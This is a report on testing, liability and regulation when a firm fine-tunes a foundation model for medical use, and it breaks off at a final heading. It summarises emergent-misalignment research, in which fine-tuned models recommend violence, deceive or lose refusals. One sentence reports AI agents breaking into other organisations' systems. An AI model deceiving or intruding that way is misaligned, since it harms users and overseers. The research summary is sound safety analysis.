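How much of the developer's testing carries over depends mainly on whether the firm changes the weights.

| Developer's result | If the firm changes only instructions and documents | If the firm trains an adapter or the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data, compute and energy used for the base model | Holds | Holds, but the firm must add its own |
| Speed and memory | Holds for similar requests on the same hardware | Usually holds if the firm merges the adapter into the weights |
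| General ability | A good guide | A starting point for new tests |
| Refusals, honesty and bias | A guide, though instructions can change the answers | Does not hold until the firm repeats the tests |
| Filters around a hosted model | Holds while the developer keeps the same filters | Needs new tests, and does not apply to downloaded weights |

It is safer to assume that a base model's bad test results still apply after adaptation than that its good ones do. If the developer reports that the base model often misreads Portuguese, and a firm trains it only on English letters, the firm should assume the weakness is still there. It should not assume that a good score for refusals still holds. If the firm downloads a repackager's quantised copy, it should also run its own tests before any training.

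The base model influences how fine-tuning turns out. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well-behaved its answers would be afterwards. This might eventually help firms choose a base model, but they would still need to test the adapted model.

### How harmless data can weaken safe behaviour

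A model can become less likely to refuse dangerous requests even if its new training data contains nothing harmful. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found this in several model families and in models adapted for biomedicine, finance and law. It attributes the change to forgetting. Safety training often has only a shallow effect, so later training on other things can easily disturb it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes the same problem in a small Llama model fine-tuned on ordinary medical questions.

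*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant safety benefit overall from medical fine-tuning. The UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe, and the effect on MedGemma depended on the model's size. A firm therefore can't assume that a model is safer because it gives better medical answers.

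Adaptation does not always cause this damage. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on harmless answers to the prompts from their harmful datasets, and these models behaved hardly any worse. The researchers made only one pass through the data, at a low learning rate, so a firm that trains for longer may see a larger effect.

### Emergent misalignment

Harmful training data can affect a model's behavior far outside the subject of that data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make quick money or arguing that humanity should be eradicated. They did not see this in a comparison model trained on secure code. They called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

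How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, found the effect again, and extended it to 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model twice on secure code and twice on insecure code, using different random seeds. The models then completed each of 240 neutral sentences three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

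Only two of the 12 open models became clearly misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more did so in only one run, including Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size as the medical firm's base model. It scored about 1.0 point below the secure-code version in the first run and 2.1 points below it in the second, and only the second difference was statistically significant. The firm should therefore test every model it trains, even when it repeats an earlier recipe exactly.

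In most of the affected runs, the model learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training. The last copy without significant misalignment had already learned 93% of the task on average, and 87% for Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not offer such copies, so they trained GPT-4o at a much lower learning rate, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

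Early stopping worked much less well with medical data. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. None could keep 90% of the task performance without becoming misaligned. This is partly because the test sentences concern harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training data. Seven of the 12 also became less truthful in general, and most of those cases were avoidable.

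The medical firm is unlikely to train on a dataset of only reckless advice. A few bad examples among many good ones are probably less dangerous, although the experiments below don't establish a safe proportion. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice gave misaligned answers to 27% of unrelated prompts. The rate was 35% for financial advice and 27% for sports advice. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half the training data was similarly harmful and the rest was ordinary conversations. Only one of six models showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%.

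*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training examples. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths matched, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. A firm that finds a quick cure should check it on new questions before relying on it.

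Some fixes also work only in certain contexts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three common fixes. Particular contexts, including harmless ones, still triggered misaligned behaviour afterwards, though less often than before. The firm should therefore test the complete product, with its real instructions and documents, as well as the model alone.

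A single score for misalignment can miss a lot. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, using 3,202 test items, on eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data and calculated each change as

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards, the shift is 0.5, because the rate has moved halfway to its maximum. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

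| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in coherent answers | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 points | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 points | +0.3 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 points | +0.2 points |

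Gemma 4's average score barely changed, but its deception score got much worse. The insecure-code dataset produced an average rate of zero across all the models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but it still raised discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

Qwen3.8's good result may be due more to the adapter than to the model, since the adapter left an important part of 48 of the model's 64 layers unchanged. Each combination also had only one training run, which is a serious limitation because Schreiber and Goldstein's runs differed so much.

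### How one error spreads to many products

Adaptation usually leaves unchanged whatever the new data doesn't cover. If the base model confuses two drugs with similar names, and the firm's letters rarely mention either, the adapted model will probably confuse them too. A pharmacy product that another firm built on the same base might make the same mistake. A hospital that used one product to check the other would see them agree and accept the mistake as correct.

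Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a group sharing an algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm would make each member's decisions more accurate when used alone. This can happen even when nothing goes unusually wrong.

For example, suppose two hospitals each hire one nurse from the same applicants, one of whom is outstanding. An algorithm ranks her too low for either hospital to hire 10% of the time, while a hospital's own interviewers overlook her 20% of the time. If both hospitals use the algorithm, neither hires her 10% of the time. If each relies on its own interviewers, and their mistakes are independent, both overlook her only 4% of the time.

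If chance decides which hospital chooses first, each hires her 48% of the time when both interview and 45% when both use the algorithm. But neither gains by going back to interviews alone, because a hospital that interviews while the other uses the algorithm hires her only 44% of the time.

The loss to the group can be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on this loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It does not establish how large the loss could be in other models of shared algorithms.

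Even a small total loss can fall heavily on a few people. Suppose four employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all four will reject one good applicant in 10,000, but if they use the same system, all four will reject one in ten. An employer that tests only its own system will find a 10% error rate in both cases.

*Picking on the Same Person* found in experiments that systems trained on the same data produced more similar outcomes for individuals. The results for systems that shared a foundation model were mixed and depended significantly on how the model was adapted for each system.

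Using a different base model protects only partly against shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models with the same developer or basic design, but also between more accurate models, so better models seem to be converging on the same mistakes. Shared errors also make tests less reliable when one model marks another's answers, so doctors should mark at least a sample themselves.

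In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. The medical firm would probably gain more from giving its model accurate documents than from polling several models.

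Some shared errors are faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. All 37 picked the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did so on another six. Some of this agreement arose because the official answers were wrong. If the firm's model and a rival's both give answers that don't match the answer key, a doctor should check the key first.

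### Whether one repair reaches everyone

Defenders of a shared base can reply that it spreads repairs as well as errors. With so many users, somebody is likely to notice a fault sooner, and one developer can then correct it for a thousand firms that would otherwise each have to do so separately. Whether a firm receives the repair depends on how it gets the model.

The argument works best for hosted models that customers use without fine-tuning. The developer changes the model or its filters once, and every customer on the current version gets the change. But the change can cause a new problem, as the filter added to Claude Fable 5 did for programmers. Customers who stay on an older version to keep their test results valid may not get the repair.

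Fine-tuned hosted models are harder to repair. The developer can immediately improve a filter around them, but correcting the base model's weights means each customer needs a new adapter and new tests.

Once users have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't install it for them. If a popular Qwen model had a serious fault, everyone who had built on it would need to hear about the correction, download it and rebuild their own version. Some would first have to wait for a repackager to repackage the corrected model. The developer would not know about private copies like the medical firm's.

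A firm with its own copy of the model can repair a fault without waiting for the developer. If the model confuses two drugs, the firm can add correct examples to its training data or have a program check for the confusion. However, the repair helps only the firm's own customers unless the firm reports the fault. If models from several developers share a mistake, no single repair can remove it from all of them.

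### What the firm needs from the developer

The medical firm can test what its product does, but it needs the developer's help to interpret the results. If the base model saw the test questions in pretraining, for instance, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. The firm should ask for:

- the exact version of the model, a record of changes and advance notice of new ones
- test results, with the questions, instructions and settings needed to repeat them
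- known weaknesses, including languages and medical subjects in which the model does badly
- a description of the training data and its overlap with common tests
- the filters and other safeguards that were in place during the developer's tests
- a contact for reporting faults, and a promise to pass on serious ones that others report.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures how much of this kind of information developers publish. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check each company against 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 developers. These are its results for the information most useful in testing an adapted model.

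| Information | Developers that publish it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Record of changes to the model | 13 |
| Rules for numbering and retiring versions | 7 |
| Results of ability tests at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those risk tests | 1 |
| Evidence that safety measures work | 3 |
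| Size of the training data | 5 |

Nearly all developers publish capability test results for their models, but only AI21 Labs and IBM provide what another firm would need to rerun those tests on an adapted model. Only IBM does so for risk tests. Six developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Amazon, publish no rules for versioning their models, so their customers may find it hard to tell which model they have tested.

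Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This overstates the decline in openness because the researchers made the test harder. They introduced 55 new indicators and left only nine unchanged. But some companies did become less open and stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before. Only 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% a year earlier.

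Developers that publish a model's weights don't always disclose much else about it. Among those that publish weights, IBM scored 95, the highest any developer has received so far, but DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. The medical firm is most likely to download a model from Alibaba or Meta. Alibaba met none of the indicators on risks or on safety measures in the model, and Meta met one of the five on risks and none on safety measures. Disclosure about training data had not improved by August 2026, when Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of how the developer had put its data together.

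The Index covers models that were current in May 2025, such as Llama 4 and OpenAI's o3. It counts only what developers tell the public and does not measure safety. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much better than the rest. A large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the developers' individual reports. The medical firm can start with these and ask about whatever is missing before it signs a contract. If it downloads the weights under a public licence instead, it may have nobody to ask and should budget for more testing.

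## Finding out who is legally responsible for an adapted model

The medical firm's fine-tuning used about 1/33,000 of the computing that would make the firm responsible for the adapted model under the EU's AI Act. But the Act has separate duties for finished products, and the firm would have to meet those in full if its software counts as a high-risk medical device. Compensation for injured patients falls under other rules, which apply regardless of the amount of computing used. From December 9, 2026, the firm can have to pay under those rules for faults it inherited from the base model.

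### The EU's tests for an adapted model

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't define how much fine-tuning that takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give figures for this, measured in training compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

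| Question, in order | Line | Medical firm |
|---|---|---|
| Is the base a general-purpose model? | Above 10^23 FLOP, and able to generate text, speech, or images or video from text | Yes, at 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Does the Act presume that it carries systemic risk? | Above 10^25 FLOP | No, at 63% of the line |
| Does the firm become the provider of the modified model? | Above a third of the base model's training compute, here 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | No, at 6.3 × 10^19 |
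| What if the firm can't find out or estimate the base model's compute? | Above 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24 if the base carries systemic risk | No, at about 530 times below the lower line |

The first compute threshold is only a guide. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold can be if its abilities are unusually broad. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that may be.

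Systemic risk means a risk, specific to the most capable models, of serious harm to health, security or society that can spread along the supply chain. The developer must count all the compute that added to the model's abilities, including compute it used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data with other models. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training a teacher model for distillation. If the developer of the medical firm's base model spent another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the model would reach the compute threshold. The developer would then have two weeks to notify the Commission. It could argue for an exemption because the model is not among the most advanced, but not because its safeguards make it safe enough.

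The medical firm would have to train the whole model on 5 trillion tokens to cross the one-third threshold. Continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens would use only 4% of that compute. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the guidelines suggest that who controls the weights may help determine whether the customer or the developer made the change.

Under the fallback figures, a firm could become a provider simply because the developer kept its training compute secret. Training on those 200 billion tokens would take 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is far below a third of the original model's real training compute but 2.5 times the lower fallback figure. The firm can usually avoid this by estimating the original model's compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. But many developers don't publish the number of tokens, so a firm that plans heavy training should ask for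 the FLOP figure in its contract.

### What a modifier has to do

A firm that crosses the one-third line has to meet these duties only for its own changes:

- write technical documentation for the authorities, and information for other firms that build on the modified model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law that covers the data it added
- publish a summary of that data
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

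If the base model carries systemic risk, the modifier must also evaluate the modified model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents and notify the Commission.

Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties and don't need to appoint a representative, but they must still meet the two duties about training data. Open weights alone don't qualify a model for the exemption, because the Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use or require further permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires such permission above 700 million monthly users, so Meta probably can't claim the exemption for that model. Alibaba releases many Qwen models under the Apache licence, which has no such limit.

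A firm can also become a model's provider without training anything, if the developer has clearly excluded use of the model in the EU and the firm builds it into a product and sells that product there. The medical firm should look for such a clause before it downloads any weights.

### Cursor's Composer models

Few firms come close to the one-third threshold, but Cursor appears to have far exceeded it. Its programming model Composer 2, released in March 2026, started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor did not mention this at launch. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the connection became known only after Moonshot employees examined the model, and a Cursor founder admitted that leaving it out had been "a miss". Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor used Kimi under an authorised commercial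 partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosted the training.

Cursor employee Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2, as quoted by Digital Applied (2026). For Composer 2.5, which started from the same base, Cursor says its own share was 85%.

| Model | Base model's share of compute | Cursor's share | Cursor's compute compared with the base | Compared with the one-third line |
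|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 25% | 75% | 3 times | 9 times |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 85% | 5.7 times | 17 times |

The one-third test counts compute that contributes directly to changing the weights, and it is unclear how much of the compute used to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning qualifies. But the Commission would have to exclude 89% of Cursor's compute for Composer 2, or 94% for Composer 2.5, to bring either model down to the one-third threshold.

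Composer may also be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though its base is not. Kimi K2, the model before K2.5, uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* attributes 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute to Kimi K2 and another 7.5% to the training that turned K2 into K2.5. That would put Kimi K2.5 at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP and Composer 2.5 at about 4 × 10^25. BestHub is a weak source for the split, but even if Kimi K2 made up the whole 15%, Composer 2.5's total would be 2 × 10^25. Both totals include the compute used to produce the starting weights, as the guidelines require, and both exceed the 10^25 threshold.

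Cursor could argue that Composer is not general-purpose because it only writes code. The guidelines count code as text but exclude models that are good at only a narrow set of tasks. Cursor's argument might work for a tool that completes lines of code. It seems weaker for a model that plans projects and discusses them with its user, and the Commission would have to look at what else Composer can do.

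The question may not matter for much longer, because Cursor is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute, and would be that model's developer or co-developer under any test. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and that Cursor has told two US congressional committees it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

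### Duties for the finished product

A firm that never changes a weight can still have extensive duties as the provider of a high-risk AI system. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a firm becomes one if it

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

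In the first case, the two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives an example of a system being put to a new purpose. A company licenses a general chat system and uses it, with only a template of instructions, to rank job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if it buys the chat system for all its staff and someone in human resources uses it to summarise CVs. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

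For the medical firm, the answer depends mainly on whether its product is a medical device. The Act treats AI software as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software whose output doctors use to decide on diagnosis or treatment usually meets both conditions. A program that only stores and forwards letters is generally not a device. A summary feature falls in between, but a feature that recommends a dose or warns of a wrong one would be much more clearly covered.

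The firm's advertising also matters. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a system's purpose depends on what its provider writes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the Commission's draft guidance, if a firm presents a system as broadly useful and does not exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's purpose. What the medical firm writes on its website could therefore affect its legal position more than its fine-tuning does.

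The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, arrange for human oversight and prove that the system meets the rules before selling it, then monitor it afterwards. A hospital that uses the system has fewer duties, such as following the instructions and assigning trained staff to oversee it. But if the hospital sold the system to other hospitals under its own name, it would normally take over as the provider.

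Later changes are harder to judge. In one of CERRE's examples, the seller of a recruitment system replaces the foundation model inside it with a newer version. Whether this requires a new assessment depends on whether the first one allowed for the change. The medical firm will probably change its base model every year or two, so it should use its first assessment to describe the planned changes and the tests it will run after each one.

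In another example, a hospital connects AI systems from four vendors. One vendor updates a tool that scores patients' risk before surgery, making the scores more accurate. But a second vendor's alarm system uses those scores to set how closely it monitors each patient, and it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification. The medical firm's summaries could cause the same problem if another product reads them, so the firm should announce changes to their format or content in advance.

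### When the EU's rules apply

In July 2026 the EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates.

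| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| August 2, 2027 | The same duties for models already on the EU market before August 2, 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and access to essential services |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

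The medical firm therefore has until August 2028 to meet the AI Act's rules for its product, but EU law on medical devices already applies. High-risk systems in service before their deadline come under the new rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A firm that launches in 2027 could therefore be exempt from the new rules until it makes a major change, such as moving to a very different base model.

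### Enforcement and complaints

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. The requests were aimed at companies that put models on the market, not at firms that build products on an API.

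The first real dispute may be over models that a developer is still testing. The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. But the Commission considers a model's life to begin with pretraining, and it expects providers of models with systemic risk to manage the risks from then on.

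*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman saying the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". A recall of the medical firm's base model could stop its product too, which is one more reason to have a tested substitute. But the Commission cannot investigate everyone closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities, which will supervise most high-risk systems, were further behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

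A model's provider must give downstream firms information about the model's intended tasks, technical design, integration requirements and training data, unless the open-source exemption applies. If the medical firm asks for this information and gets nothing useful, it can complain through a channel that the AI Office has set up for downstream firms. The complaint must name the provider, describe the facts and explain which duty the provider has broken, so the firm should keep copies of its request and anything it received.

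A complaint could lead to an order or a fine, but not to compensation for the firm. If the base model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the firm can complain about a missing copyright policy or training-data summary, but not about missing technical documentation.

### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. That is 16 times the training compute of the medical firm's base model. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but only compute the developer uses itself counts. A firm that makes a small change to someone else's very large model therefore appears not to be covered. Cursor's next model could be covered, since ten times Composer 2.5's compute would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

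All developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model of this kind, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a very large one at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and is setting up an office to supervise them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

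A federal law could override both. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal for a national law to replace them. The order cannot cancel a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner want new federal duties instead. Their bill, introduced in September 2026, would create an AI Safety Board with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

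China assigns responsibility based on the service, not the amount of computing. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI hold anyone who offers a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API, responsible for the content it generates. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. If the medical firm offered a health chatbot to the Chinese public, it would be responsible for the chatbot's output even if another company had done all the training. Under technical guidance from February 2024, firms that build on another company's model should choose one already filed with the authorities. The 2023 measures don't cover research or internal tools that the public can't use.

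| Law | Who is responsible | What makes an adapting firm responsible |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | The model's provider | Using more than a third of the base model's compute |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Its name, a substantial modification or a new purpose |
| California SB 53 | The developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Using that much compute itself |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Much the same as in California |
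| China's interim measures | Whoever offers the service to the public | Offering the adapted service |

### What compute thresholds miss

A small amount of training can greatly change how a model behaves, as Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment with reckless medical advice showed. Training the 70-billion-parameter base model on 6,000 examples of such advice, each 500 tokens long, would take about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP and cost roughly $2 in chip time. That is 1.7 million times too little compute to cross the one-third line, though the modified model might be unsafe to use.

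The Commission could still act in an extreme case, because the underlying test in its guidelines is whether the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk changed significantly, and the one-third compute figure is only an indication of that. But a firm relying on the figure would have no reason to expect the Commission to act, and a regulator that checks only compute would never find the model.

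The Commission set the line relative to the base model's training compute because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a model with more parameters. But the line also rises with the number of tokens the base model was trained on, which doesn't affect how much compute fine-tuning takes. If two models of the same size were trained on 5 and 15 trillion tokens, a firm could use three times as much compute to modify the second before becoming its provider. For a base model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the line is 3.3 × 10^25, more than three times the compute at which the Act presumes that a new model carries systemic risk.

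Changes by different firms can also add up. If one firm modifies a model using 30% of the original training compute and a second firm then uses the same amount, neither crosses the threshold, although the final model has been trained with 60% more compute than the original.

Some very capable original models fall below the compute thresholds set for them. DeepSeek-V3, the base of the reasoning model R1, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the usual rule for estimating compute, which is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Kaplan, and so would not count as frontier models in California. Distillation makes it easier for a capable model to stay below a threshold, since the EU does not count the compute used to train the teacher model.

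Still, a compute threshold is easier to apply than a test of abilities, because a developer can calculate its compute before training begins and a regulator can check the figure against chip records. The high threshold for modifiers also keeps the number of providers manageable. If everyone who published a Qwen derivative had to write documentation for the authorities, a unit of 36 people could read only a small fraction of it.

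Compute therefore works reasonably well for deciding which original models to examine more closely, provided regulators can add models it misses. The EU can do this by designating a model or changing the threshold, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year. Compute is a much weaker guide to the danger of adapted models. The high-risk rules partly make up for this because they depend on a product's purpose, but they won't help with a harmful model that someone publishes for no particular use.

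### Who compensates an injured patient

The Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability. If the medical firm's software misstates a dose and a patient suffers harm, the main EU law will be the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Member states have to write it into their national laws. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

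The patient can claim against both the manufacturer of the finished product and the manufacturer of a defective component. A base model will probably count as a component, though courts have not yet confirmed this.

| Cause of the wrong dose | Medical firm | Base model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's training data or instructions | Liable | Should have a defence |
| A defect already in the base model | Liable | Probably liable too, if it supplied the model commercially |
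| A faulty update to a model that the developer hosts | Liable | Probably liable too |

When both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either one. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other. The hospital may also be liable, but under national rules on medical negligence.

Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A university that publishes a model for research might qualify. Alibaba's case is less clear, since it gives Qwen away but also sells hosting for the same models. If the developer is exempt, the medical firm remains liable for the finished product and has nobody to share the cost with.

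A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself. Where safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new danger or increases an existing one. An adapter trained with little compute could meet this test, so a firm could be far below the AI Act's one-third threshold and still be fully liable for what its adapter does.

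The directive also makes complex cases easier for patients, who won't have to find the fault among a model's 70 billion parameters. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the claim is likely to be right.

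The firm might still need to find it to recover money from the developer. For each summary, the firm should record the versions of the base model and adapter, the instructions, and any documents that the software retrieved. It should store these records securely for a long time, as far as privacy law allows, because a patient can normally sue for up to ten years after the product reached the market, or up to 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

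### What contracts shift to the customer

A contract between the firm and the developer cannot take away the patient's rights, but it can determine which company ends up paying. Developers' standard terms leave most of the risk with the customer. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend business customers against claims that the service infringed someone's copyright, with exceptions for some changes and combinations the customer made. They offered little assurance that the output would be correct, and generally capped their liability at the previous 12 months' fees.

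At $1.65 per million tokens, the medical firm would pay a host about $60,000 a year. Suppose the contract had this kind of cap, and a court awarded a patient $500,000 for an error that came entirely from the base model. If the cap was valid under national law, the firm would recover at most $60,000, and it or its insurer would have to pay the other $440,000.

Open-weight licences offer even less protection. The MIT and Apache licences provide the model without warranty and exclude liability as far as the law allows. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence does the same and also requires the user to cover Meta's costs if a third party makes a claim over the user's product. Some licences have conditions that apply only to large firms. Digital Applied reports that a company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name Kimi K2.5 in products that use the model.

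Usage rules can transfer risk too. OpenAI's rules forbid customers from giving tailored medical advice without involving a licensed professional. If the medical firm let patients use its software without a doctor, it could lose access to the model and any protection the contract gave it.

A small firm usually can't change these terms, but a larger customer may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap for injuries caused by the base model, a duty to report known defects, and access to the developer's records if a patient sues. If the developer refuses, the firm should ask its insurer whether the policy covers errors in a model that another company trained. A policy that covers only the firm's own mistakes would exclude defects in the base model, which the firm can't inspect.

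## Deciding where a duty should fall

A law should normally place a duty on the company that can prevent the harm most cheaply, which depends on the harm. Cloud owners can do most about where data centres get their power, developers about the misuse of models, and downstream firms about whether a product suits its purpose. But a rule that covers only one of these companies can do damage. In one economic model, a weak safety rule for downstream firms alone leaves the finished product less safe than no rule.

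### Five questions to ask

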